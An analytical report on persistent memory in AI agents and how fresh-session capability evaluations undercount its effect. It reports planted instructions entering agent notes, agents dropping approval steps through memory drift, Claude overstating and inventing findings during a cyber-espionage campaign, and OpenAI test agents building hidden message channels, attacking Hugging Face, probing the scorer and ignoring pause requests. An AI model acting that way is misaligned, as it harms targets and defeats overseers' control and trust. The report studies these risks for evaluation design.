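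Retrieval caused the failures on linked facts and long histories, but the harm after tools, facts or preferences changed came from keeping notes too long. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, tests whether agents keep outdated notes and whether they write bad ones. Each of its 60 traps spans three sessions. The first two give the agent evidence, and the third tests whether it uses that evidence properly. In some traps, a fact about the software's structure has become false. In others, a test fails at random, and the agent should avoid recording a cause it has no evidence for.

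### When the environment never resets

An agent at work may start a task with half-finished files and the effects of its own earlier mistakes, as well as its notes. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) describes an experiment in which Romain Froger and co-authors tested agents under these conditions. They turned two benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into continuous sequences in which the conversation, memory, files and effects of earlier actions carried over from one task to the next.

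Agents that did well on separate tasks became less reliable in these sequences. The problem came from what they kept from earlier tasks, which included more than memory. An agent could fail because of an old note, a file that an earlier task had damaged, or a conversation that had grown too long. Separating these causes would require resetting one at a time.

Froger and co-authors then used reinforcement learning on sequences of tasks to teach agents how an action in one task affects later ones. Training made the agents more reliable in continuous work, including on kinds of task they had not trained on. Voss gives no figures for the original loss or the improvement. This training changes the model's weights, so the agents got better at working in a cluttered environment rather than at writing notes.

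*LongDS-Bench* (2026) reset the code environment once during long data-analysis tasks. The reset helped agents whose later answers had been mostly wrong and hurt those whose later answers had been mostly right. A reset removes bad intermediate results, but it also removes good ones that the agent then has to rebuild. Agents took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than at the start, which suggests that they increasingly relied on what they had already built.

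Part of the apparent benefit to weak agents may be due to chance. The researchers grouped tasks by accuracy without a reset, then used the same results as the baseline for measuring the effect of a reset. Some tasks would fall into the weakest group through bad luck and improve on any second attempt, while some in the strongest group would get worse. Running the tasks twice without a reset would show how much of the difference comes from chance.

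### Drift in behaviour and planted notes

Memory can also change how an agent does its work. In the WebArena reruns by Ye and colleagues, a map website sometimes failed to load directions. One task asked whether Duquesne University is within an hour's drive of Pittsburgh Airport. The agent took the coordinates from the page address and used the haversine formula to calculate the shortest distance over the Earth's surface, which was 21.7 kilometres. It multiplied this by 1.3 to allow for bends in the road and concluded that the drive would take less than an hour.

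The answer was correct, and the agent saved the method as a reliable fallback. It retrieved the note in later tasks, and the earlier the note entered the memory, the more often the agent used it. The agent began to routinely use a workaround for a broken page, although the tasks were meant to test use of the website. The grader rewarded the right answer and could not penalize the method.

Safe behaviour could drift in the same way. Suppose the accounting agent asks before deleting duplicate invoices, and a manager approves five times in a row. The agent might write "The manager approves deletion of duplicates", and a later rewrite might shorten this to "Deletions are approved". Each session would follow its notes, and the agent would stop asking for approval before deleting.

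A change to an agent's memory can raise its test score while making it less careful. In the WebArena study, some notes included advice to seek the user's confirmation, but the test had no user to reply, so the agent could wait until time ran out. The note writer was later instructed to avoid recommending human confirmation. That suited the benchmark, but an agent that handles real payments would lose a useful precaution. These experiments measured task success and did not track whether an agent's goals changed.

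An outsider could also plant a false note. An agent might read a web page that contains a hidden instruction and save a summary that includes it. In a later session, the agent would find the instruction among its own notes, with nothing to show that it came from an outsider. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* warns that malicious content from one task could affect later ones in this way.

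In a small controlled test, *More Memory, Worse Agents* measured the effect of false notes that the researchers supplied. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for AppWorld, one correct and one wrong, and Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted the same 30 tasks with each set. It solved 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the wrong ones. Compared with having no skills, it solved about one fewer task with the wrong skills and five more with the correct ones.

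False notes can still do harm. Qwen failed most of the tasks without any skills, so it had few successes to lose, and a stronger agent would have more. ACE lost little accuracy when one lesson in five was harmful, but an attacker would choose errors deliberately rather than scatter them at random. A note that gives the wrong account number for payments could do serious damage while barely changing the agent's average score. Deleting the note might not be enough, because the agent could relearn the number from transcripts of the payments.

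## Memory in deployed systems and in reported incidents

Most experiments give one agent one memory and a fixed sequence of tasks. In a company, hundreds of agents may share the same notes while the software, customers and models change. The company has to decide who may edit a note, how large the memory may grow and how to undo a mistake. Anthropic and Nous Research, which both document their designs in detail, have made very different choices.

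### Claude's shared memory stores

In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a session starts with nothing from earlier work unless the developer attaches a memory store. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store as a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as an ordinary folder. The service gives the agent the folder's location and a description of its contents, and the agent reads and edits the files with its usual tools.

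A session can have up to eight stores, and the developer can make any of them read-only. An accounting firm might give all its agents a read-only store of company rules and give each client's agent a second, editable store. If an agent picked up a planted instruction from a web page, it could save the instruction in that client's store but could not change the company rules.

Two agents may try to change the same note at once. Developers can use a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the note's text, to keep one agent from overwriting the other's change. Suppose agents A and B both read the note on bank exports, and A changes it. When B submits its change, the hash of the version it read no longer matches the current note, so the service rejects the change and B has to read the new version before trying again. This check could have prevented the overwriting that lost contract terms in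 Anthropic's legal wiki, but it would not stop A and B from writing contradictory notes in different files.

Each store holds up to 10,000 memories. When it is full, the agent can still edit old notes but can't add new ones. This limit does little to control errors, because a full store with 4% of its notes wrong would contain 400 wrong notes. Anthropic's *Dreams* acknowledges that stores accumulate "duplicates, contradictions, and stale entries" and offers consolidation as the remedy. Consolidation writes a new store and leaves the original unchanged, so a person can compare the two and discard the new one. Each pass covers at most 100 sessions, according to *Claude Managed Agents*, a guide to the product. A company that runs 1,000 sessions a day would need ten passes a day to review them all.

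The service also saves a version of a note each time the note changes and records which session made the change. A developer can find out when a wrong rule appeared and restore the old text. The service may delete old versions after 30 days, although it always keeps the recent versions of a note that still exists. If an agent deletes a correct month-end rule in March and nobody notices until May, the rule may be impossible to recover. Restoring a note also does not undo any work that agents did while following the wrong version.

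### Hermes Agent's two small files

Hermes Agent, the harness that appeared in Continual-ARC as hermes-agent, keeps its main memory in two small files, which it loads in full at the start of every session. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, one file holds up to 2,200 characters of notes about the work and the other holds up to 1,375 characters about the user, for a total of about 1,300 tokens.

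If a new entry doesn't fit, the harness rejects it and shows the agent the existing entries. The agent has to shorten or remove something before it can save the new lesson. Outdated notes therefore can't pile up as they did in Sonnet 3.7's 413 Pokémon files, but the agent soon runs out of room. The work file typically holds 8 to 15 entries, so an agent that saves one lesson a day would have to start dropping or merging entries within about two weeks. In IBM's study, DeepSeek-V3.2 did much better with 191 guidelines than with 12, so a limit this tight could hurt some models' performance.

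Hermes Agent can partly work around the limit in two ways. It can store a procedure as a skill, which it loads only when relevant, and it can search the full text of all its past conversations. A search may still find a fact that the agent has dropped from its notes, but only if the agent decides to look for it.

The harness loads the notes only once per session, so a new note has no effect until the next session begins. On messaging apps, a single session can last for weeks. Nous Research advises users to start a new session whenever a task ends, because otherwise the agent hardly ever uses what it has saved.

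An earlier version of the harness let models replace a whole entry. Nous Research removed this option because models used it to change one detail and erased the other facts in the entry. Small models also often claim to have saved something when they haven't, so the company advises users to open the file and check. The harness scans new entries for signs of planted instructions, and users can require their approval for every change, though this setting is off by default. Nous Research also warns against letting two agents write to the same memory, because each would build on the other's entries until the notes reflected neither agent's work.

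### What customers report

The best-known figures for deployed memory come from Rakuten, a technology company with businesses in online shopping, travel and finance. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives Rakuten's results as 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower costs and 34% shorter waiting times. In Anthropic's talk *Memory and dreaming for self-learning agents* (2026), a product manager named Mahes said first-pass errors fell by 90%. An interview that Anthropic published with a Rakuten manager also gives a figure of 97%, but for "initial critical errors".

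Out of every 100 original mistakes, a 97% fall leaves three and a 90% fall leaves ten, more than three times as many. The figures may refer to different dates or different agents, or "critical" may exclude minor mistakes. Rakuten supplied the results, and Anthropic, which sells the product, published them without giving the starting error rate, the number of tasks or the period of comparison.

Other changes could account for much of the improvement. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* mentions that the same manager had worked through nearly a dozen launches of new Claude models. Suppose an agent made 100 errors a week, and a new model cut this to 40, better instructions cut it to 20, and memory cut it to three. The company could truthfully report 97% fewer errors, although memory accounted for only 17 of the 97 errors eliminated.

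The right baseline also depends on what a company would do without memory. Netflix's agents save corrections that people make during a conversation, so staff do not have to update prompts by hand as often. Comparing these agents with ones that have no notes would exaggerate the benefit, because Netflix's staff were already writing notes for them.

Wisedocs, which uses agents to verify documents, reports that memory made verification 30% faster, again without details of the comparison. Harvey, a legal AI company, tested dreaming on one of its own benchmarks, and Mahes said the task completion rate rose sixfold. A benchmark can hold the tasks constant, which makes this closer to an experiment. But Mahes did not give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%. Mahes also did not say whether the agents already had memory before dreaming was added.

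Mahes also used a staged demonstration to show how memory might save time. One agent investigates an alert about a computer service and saves its findings. A few minutes later the same alert starts another agent, which reads the note and skips most of the investigation. A dreaming pass over a week of sessions then finds that several alerts came exactly 60 seconds after a surge in processor use, a pattern that no single session could reveal. It suggests that the software may be repeating failed requests inefficiently, though this is still a guess.

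Even an accurate figure of 97% would not show that agents keep improving the longer a company uses them. If one recurring mistake caused most of the errors, a single note could prevent them within a day. A company could test for continued improvement by giving memory to different teams in different months, keeping the model the same for all of them, and plotting errors against the number of sessions since each team started. Teams still waiting for memory would serve as a comparison. The customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a similar gradual rollout.

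Not all company reports are favourable. Theahura's company found no benefit from stored transcripts, and IBM found none in its first product test because of a bug.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Written records can help agents continue an operation, share findings while working in parallel, or apply lessons from one operation to the next. Only the last could make their capability compound across operations. Reports of misuse and accidents often describe all three as agents "learning" or "building on" earlier work.

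In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and a handful of confirmed intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

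Throughout the campaign, Claude kept structured files on what it had found, what it had taken and how far each operation had got. These files let the attackers stop and resume days later without reconstructing the earlier work, and let one operator hand an operation to another. Anthropic also found signs that the group later passed its access to additional teams. The campaign is strong evidence that written records help to continue an operation.

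The attackers' software in the campaign also divided each operation among several Claude agents and combined their results, so one agent's findings could shape the next agent's instructions. But it kept a separate context for each target, and Anthropic documents no case in which a lesson from one target improved the work on another. The attackers may have refined their software as they went, or reused Claude's files in ways that Anthropic could not see. To find out, an investigator would need to know whether later intrusions took less time or fewer attempts than earlier ones against similar targets.

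The records were also not fully reliable, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which took up some of the time the records saved. A false entry is especially harmful in a handover, because the next operator did not see the work and has less reason to doubt the entry.

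### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit security flaws by running tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each meant to work alone. According to OpenAI, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in a software service they all used.

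METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that their main goal was to learn how the test was scored.

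OpenAI found that the message board began with notes agents had written in shared storage during training, "often as a form of external memory". Other agents came across the notes, inferred that they were not alone and began to reply.

METR documents one clear case of an agent continuing another's operation. The agent that started the main board met a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and gave it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent learned from the file that the first agent had already inspected one piece of code, so it skipped that work. It later coordinated hundreds of other agents.

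Most of the activity was sharing among agents running at the same time. They exchanged discoveries, divided up work and copied one another's ways of organising it. On July 9, for example, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. Another agent came up with the same idea the next day, and it spread. One agent that copied the idea eventually had 124 entries in its mailbox.

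METR judges that the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to give the others information. This doesn't show compounding, because 1,200 agents working for up to four days can put in up to 4,800 agent-days of work. A group that large would get further than one agent even if no agent's learning helped the others learn faster.

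The clearest example of something carried from one operation to another came on July 19. In a separate evaluation, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used it to regain administrator access without having to find their own way in. METR also noticed that a later set of agents rediscovered the message board and adopted a method for proving who had written a message. In both cases, later agents reused something that earlier ones had made, but neither case shows that the later agents became better at learning.

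OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on July 6. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day. We can learn little about persistent memory from this quick recovery, because the habit was probably in the main model's weights, which erasing the board could not change. OpenAI had trained that model while the earlier board existed, and the training had rewarded the use of improvised channels.

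The agents' shared board also spread a false belief that misdirected hundreds of them. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers that the test asked for. After reading a paper about the test, they came to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, and they warned newcomers about this. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead they kept working for days, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that this did not raise their scores.

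### What field reports reveal and omit

Laboratory tests measure how well agents use the memory that researchers give them, but in the July incident, agents made their own memory out of a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. Emptying an agent's memory folder may therefore not give it a fresh session, because useful files can survive elsewhere. Agents also ignored one another's requests to pause and accidentally posted under another agent's name, which are problems that can't appear in a test with one agent.

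Neither incident included a comparison with agents that lacked the records. OpenAI had restricted access to the main model, so METR could not run it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need, including complete transcripts and the ability to run the models in similar situations. Investigators with that access could repeat the July 19 evaluation with and without the leftover material and measure how much it helped the agents.

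OpenAI also restricted METR's independent review to events between June 26 and July 13, and nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed date from July 7 or later. The best evidence of carry-over between operations comes from July 19, after that period, so it rests on OpenAI's own account. METR had so many transcripts that it relied on AI agents to read most of them. It warns that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was.

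Public reports also omit cases that nobody detects or discloses. Anthropic can see how attackers use Claude but not what they do with other companies' models, and it noticed the espionage campaign because the activity went on for a long time. OpenAI staff learned of an improvised message board on June 27 and decided the evaluation could continue. Agents may have left many other notes that no later agent read, and an investigation that starts from a successful attack is unlikely to count them.

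Customer stories leave out failures because companies have little reason to advertise them. Suppose 100 companies add memory, it has no effect at any of them, and chance changes their error rates with a standard deviation of 20%. The luckiest company would typically see about 50% fewer errors, and its story would be the one worth publishing. This selection could explain Wisedocs's 30% improvement, but Rakuten's 97% is too large. Anthropic could largely remove this bias by publishing results for every customer that turned memory on in a given month, including those that later turned it off.

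## What capability evaluations in fresh sessions measure and miss

Developers test a model before release to find out whether it can do anything dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. In most of these tests, each task starts in a fresh session, so the agent has no notes from earlier work. After release, the same model may work from a playbook that hundreds of agents have added to for months. It may then perform much better than in the test, or less reliably.

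### From a test score to a release decision

Some developers publish safety frameworks that tie test results to decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers use these frameworks to name in advance the capabilities that would be too dangerous without adequate safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. To test for this, a developer might have novices simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without it, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

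At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies signed safety commitments. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out that commitments triggered by a model's capabilities depend on accurate evaluations. It warned in 2025 that evaluations were not on track to fill that role.

A low score may only mean that the model had poor tools or unclear instructions. Evaluators therefore try to bring out its best performance, which they call elicitation. Users may still find better methods after release, so a cautious developer also leaves a margin. If S is the test score, T the threshold and m the margin, the developer releases the model without extra safeguards only if

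S + m < T

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how one independent evaluator produces its scores. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of them so that it knows how long they take. It then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. In simplified form, the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person d hours is

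p = 1 / (1 + (d / h)ᵇ)

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With a horizon of four hours and b = 1, an agent would complete an eight-hour task one time in three.

METR first tries the agent on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness and fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs each test task six times independently, about 1,000 runs in all, with limits on time and tokens. Reviewers look for cheating and check whether the agent had enough tokens. METR doesn't mention carrying memory between tasks, and runs that shared notes would no longer be independent.

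A clean start also makes the comparison with people fair, since the people METR pays don't know the project either. METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and notes that someone familiar with the project would be faster. But a new hire learns the project within a few months, which an agent can't do if every session starts fresh.

The time horizon accounts for learning within a task but not across tasks. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems and the agent has to know what it has already tried. But METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so an agent that learned to solve the last problem in ten minutes would not score any higher.

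In June 2026, before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, so METR also considered the trend from earlier models and limited information from Anthropic. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Agents also have the most opportunity to reuse their notes in projects of that length.

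### The score with memory

Let P(θ, M) be the score of a model with weights θ and memory M. A fresh test measures P(θ, ∅), where ∅ is an empty memory. After release, the agent's score is P(θ, Mₜ), where Mₜ is whatever it has saved by time t, and the test result is too low by

G(t) = P(θ, Mₜ) − P(θ, ∅)

Opus 5.5 scored 0.655 on CL-Bench's database questions without memory and 0.838 with it. If a developer set a threshold of 0.75 on such a task, a test in a fresh session would show the model below the threshold, even though it exceeds the threshold with memory. The database task isn't dangerous, but the same thing could happen with a dangerous capability.

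Evaluators give an agent good tools during elicitation because its users will have them. Many users will also have months of notes, so the same reasoning supports testing with memory. METR chooses the harness with care, and the contents of the memory folder can matter as much. On the database task, adding memory raised Opus 5.5's score twice as much as upgrading from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 did without memory. Du goes further, saying that having memory often matters more than the choice of model, although the evidence comes from a few systems that depended heavily on their memory.

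Memory can greatly improve an agent's performance on specialised work. *Magnolia* (2026) describes a computational chemistry agent of the same name that repeated parts of earlier research with its memory on and off. In one task it had to configure a simulation of how molecules fit together. Two runs with a DeepSeek model and no memory passed one and four of the ten checks, while all four runs with memory passed all ten. In another task the agent had to work out which part of a molecule could move. All five runs with memory found the correct answer, but only one of the eight runs without it did.

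A test in a fresh session would have suggested that the agent could barely do this work. But the agent's memory came from the same research, so it may have already contained the settings the tasks required. If so, the result would be good evidence that the agent can reuse what it has found, but not that it can do new chemistry.

### Whether a safety margin covers the gap

If the developer in the example had used a margin of 0.10, a model would have needed a fresh score below 0.65 to pass. Opus 5.5 scored 0.655, so it would have triggered the safeguards. Opus 5 would have passed with its fresh score of 0.564, even though it scored about 0.82 with memory.

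A margin of 0.19 would catch both models, but it would also stop a model that scores 0.60 in a fresh session and only 0.65 with notes. No single margin suits every model, because gains differ so much between models and tasks. In CL-Bench, the same system could gain a lot on one kind of work and lose on another.

A margin has to cover other sources of error besides memory. METR (2026) noted in January that different conventions for timing people could change a time horizon by more than a quarter. A hypothetical memory that halved the effective length of every task would double the horizon. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR's original plot showed the horizon of the best models doubling every four months, so this doubling would equal about four months of progress. A developer could allow for the gain from memory,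 but would first have to measure it on at least some tasks.

### Longer sessions and larger budgets

A fresh agent with enough time may rediscover whatever its notes would have contained. The database score obscures this because it also depends on efficiency. If every answer is correct, an agent scores above 0.75 only if it uses fewer than four queries per question. An agent that takes eight queries to reach the same answers falls below that threshold, even though it can answer the questions.

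The best evidence that time can replace memory comes from *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, which gave five agents short series of machine-learning problems, with and without their earlier work. Each problem had a 30-minute limit. The researchers scored the final solution out of 100, and also calculated a speed score:

U = (1 / B) ∫ best score so far dt

where B is the time limit and the integral runs from zero to B. An agent that finds a solution worth 80 after six minutes and never improves on it has a speed score of 64. If it takes 15 minutes to find the same solution, its speed score is 40.

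| Agent | Final score, fresh start | Change in final score with earlier work | Change in speed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

Agents with earlier work were ahead by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 at the deadline. Most of the speed gain came from producing a first working solution sooner, and the agents didn't improve their solutions any faster after that. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished clearly better on average, by 7.6 points. Its median gain was 1.3 points, so a few problems account for most of the average gain.

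For problems like these, a fresh test with a generous time limit would measure an agent's final ability quite well. It would miss the difference in speed, which could matter if an attacker has to finish before a defender notices.

Extra time is less useful when the agent can't work out the missing information from the task. A fresh agent can test a forecasting method repeatedly, but it can't deduce where a particular company keeps its passwords. Du cites MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks span several sessions and depend on one another. Agents with active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, while agents that relied only on a long context completed about 45%.

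*MemoryTax* (2026) seems to contradict this. It compares memory systems with putting the whole history in the context window, using questions about conversations from 19 earlier sessions. With GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 scored 78% and the full history 74%. With GPT-6 Luna, Mem0 scored 80% and the full history 92%, and with Opus 5.5 both scored 95%. Strong models therefore seem to need less help organising their history, but a fresh session gives them no history to organise. The questions also test recall, which may be easier than using old findings to complete a new task, as MemoryArena requires.

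### New tasks and repeatable results

Even if memory helped only with familiar jobs, it could still help an attacker. Someone who breaks into 30 companies does similar work each time, so notes from the first would be useful from the second onwards. Such memory would matter less for dangerous capabilities that nobody had practised. In Continual-ARC, notes and saved programs brought no measurable savings on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, but IBM's guidelines did help on AppWorld tasks that involved new apps, so some transfer is possible when the work has enough in common.

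A lack of clear feedback may limit how much memory helps on the research tasks that worry evaluators most. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's update included more open-ended work, such as designing evaluations for its staff to score. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of the models' designs useful. An agent can't easily learn from such work if it doesn't know what a good result looks like, so memory might add less here than on databases. Nobody has shown this for METR's tasks.

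Clean starts also make results easier to reproduce. Ye and colleagues found that, when an agent kept its memory, changing the order of tasks could turn a small gain into a loss. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by freezing a copy of the memory, as in Continual-ARC, and starting every test run from it. The runs can then take place in any order or at the same time, and another laboratory with the files can repeat the test. The score still depends on how the agent happened to build that memory, so evaluators need to test more than one memory, each built separately.

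### When a fresh test overstates reliability

Memory can also make an agent less reliable than it appears in fresh sessions. Froger and co-authors saw this when agents worked through continuous sequences of tasks. Because a fresh test averages over separate attempts, it also misrepresents how failures would spread.

Suppose an agent fails 1% of tasks in fresh sessions, and 20 companies each give it 1,000 tasks. Each company can expect about ten scattered failures. Then suppose that at one company the agent saves a wrong rule that spoils 200 more tasks. The average across all 20 companies rises only from ten failures to 20, but that company has about 210 failures while the others still have about ten each. Testing the agent in more fresh sessions would not show how often it saves such a rule.

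Safety tests have the same weakness. *The Memory Trap* (2026) shows that agents can draw unsafe conclusions from ordinary requests and correct procedures, without any attacker or false note. For example, an agent might treat a user's permission for one task as permission for another. In experiments on autonomy, feedback and cheating, agents overgeneralised even when they had raw transcripts, most of all on tasks with many items to process. The researchers scripted the earlier interactions and chose tasks outside the memory's scope, so the results don't measure how often this happens in practice. They recommend storing each memory with its scope and asking the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action.

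A test for this kind of harm needs the same paired design as a test for gains. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) uses a controlled comparison to identify violations that memory causes. For agents with tools, the researchers place unique strings in files that hold credentials. The agent may read these files as part of its work but must not reveal the strings. The researchers search its replies, the files it writes and its log of tool calls, because an agent can keep a password out of its reply and still copy it into a log. This check doesn't need another model to grade the results, so evaluators could easily repeat it as memory grows.

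### A protocol for testing agents with memory

An evaluator would first choose a kind of work relevant to the threshold and divide related tasks into practice tasks and test tasks. The agent works through the practice tasks, saving notes as it would after release. The evaluator freezes copies of the memory after, say, 10, 20, 40 and 80 tasks, then runs the agent on the same test tasks with each copy and with no memory. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) has a similar structure, using later probe tasks to test whether changes to an agent's saved state are associated with better performance.

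The evaluator has to separate practice and test tasks carefully, because memory can contain the answers. If someone puts a finished attack program in the memory folder, a high score is weak evidence of the agent's ability. Test tasks should share methods or surroundings with the practice tasks but need different solutions. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* also hid the names of well-known datasets from its agents so that they couldn't recognise them and apply solutions learned in training.

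Comparing several kinds of memory helps to find the source of a gain.

| What the agent starts with | What a change from an empty memory would show |
|---|---|
| Its own notes from related tasks | The total effect of memory |
| Notes of similar length from unrelated tasks | The effect of general advice, or of reading any notes |
| Another agent's notes from related tasks | Whether someone can pass on a capability by copying files |
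| Notes that a recent change has made outdated | How much harm old notes do |

In a follow-up experiment on energy forecasting, *Continual AutoResearch* gave fresh agents summaries of either related or unrelated earlier experiments. The related summaries led to better first solutions with three of the four models tested. But with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds of summary raised the final score by similar amounts compared with no summary. Without the unrelated summaries as a control, the researchers might have credited those gains to knowledge of forecasting.

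A weak model may be able to use copied notes that it couldn't have written, as Qwen did with GLM's notes in Continual-ARC. A developer that tests a small model only with notes that model wrote could miss this. Attackers could also share a playbook, so the memory that matters may be the best one in circulation. An evaluator can't find that memory by searching, just as it can't find the best possible prompt, so even a careful test gives only a lower limit on what the agent could do.

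*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) offers a design for testing how agents handle outdated notes. The test makes small changes to an agent's surroundings without telling the agent. Later tasks rely on both changed and unchanged facts, so the agent has to discard its notes selectively. The designers check in advance that an agent can discover each fact with the tools it has. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends separate tests of whether an agent can recall a fact, trace its source, correct it and delete it. An agent could pass the recall test even if what it remembers is wrong.

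Inspecting an agent's memory files can't replace running the tests, because an agent can write good notes and still use them poorly. In the simulated markets of *LiveMACE* (2026), Gemini built the largest memory of the models compared. Its notes scored 0.938 for quality, but its use of them scored 0.497, the lowest of all the models.

The evaluator should also choose the tasks and the number of runs before seeing any results. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports that the score on a presentation task rose from 0.40 without memory to 0.80 with frozen memory. The paper says its comparisons use selected, unmatched earlier runs, so they illustrate how memory can help but can't show how much it usually helps.

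### The slope and when to test again

Tests at several memory sizes give a slope as well as a level. Suppose an agent scores 0.60 with no memory, 0.64 after 10 practice tasks, 0.67 after 20 and 0.70 after 40. It is gaining 0.03 with each doubling. If that continued, it would reach a threshold of 0.75 after

40 × 2^(0.05 / 0.03) ≈ 127 tasks

At 20 tasks a day, that is less than a week of work. The next test, at 80 tasks, should give 0.73 if the trend holds. A score of 0.70 would suggest a plateau, so the developer could wait longer before testing again.

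Including the first point on such a curve can be misleading. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* reports that on some of its problems, most agents had a larger speed advantage on every later task than on the first. But neither version of an agent has earlier work to draw on when it starts the first task, so the comparison shows that earlier work helps but doesn't show whether it helps more each time. To find that out, evaluators have to compare the advantage on the second task with the advantage on the third, fourth and fifth.

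A developer has reason to repeat its tests when it has a new model, but an agent's memory can grow for months while the model stays the same. The developer could also test again each time the amount of stored work doubles, or when agents that used to keep separate notes begin to share them. This is practical if the memory is on the developer's own servers. If customers keep the files on their own computers, the developer may not know how large the files are, and would have to test agents with memories larger than any it expects customers to build.

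### What the tests would cost

An ordinary evaluation with 100 test tasks and six runs per task takes 600 runs. Testing four sizes of memory adds 2,400, and a control with unrelated notes adds 600. Building six memories of each kind, relevant and unrelated, adds 960 because each memory takes 80 practice tasks. The total is 4,560 runs, more than seven times the original number. An evaluator with less money could test only an empty memory and the largest one, which would take 1,680 runs.

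The practice tasks also have to run in order, so 80 two-hour tasks would take 160 hours, or nearly a week, though the agents can build the six memories in parallel. METR's standard evaluation already takes at least one to two weeks. *SCLATE* (2026) describes a simulated clock that keeps real time while an agent works and skips the time it spends waiting. Evaluators could use one to include a reply that arrives three days later without waiting three days, but it wouldn't shorten the work itself.

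Specialists' time may cost more than running the agents. One pass through all of CL-Bench cost between $7.60 and $62.80, while two or three specialists spent an average of 2.14 hours each on every round of checking a task. Testing stronger models will also require longer and harder sequences of tasks. METR had already run short of single tasks hard enough for Mythos 5, and it would now need groups of related tasks that are just as hard.

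The full protocol is most useful for models that are close to a threshold without memory. If a fresh agent is already above the threshold, the developer needs the safeguards whatever the memory adds. If an agent with a large memory is still far below the threshold on a few representative tasks, further tests are probably unnecessary.

### Perplexity as a limit on capability

OpenAI has proposed a measure that requires no agent tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits and not cross one until they had made enough progress in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

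The usual figure is the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss:

L = −(1 / N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gives to each actual token after reading the ones before it. Lower values are better. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI uses its own internal code as the test text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability of the actual token rose from 37% to 47%.

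In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's December reply, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. It also reports that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

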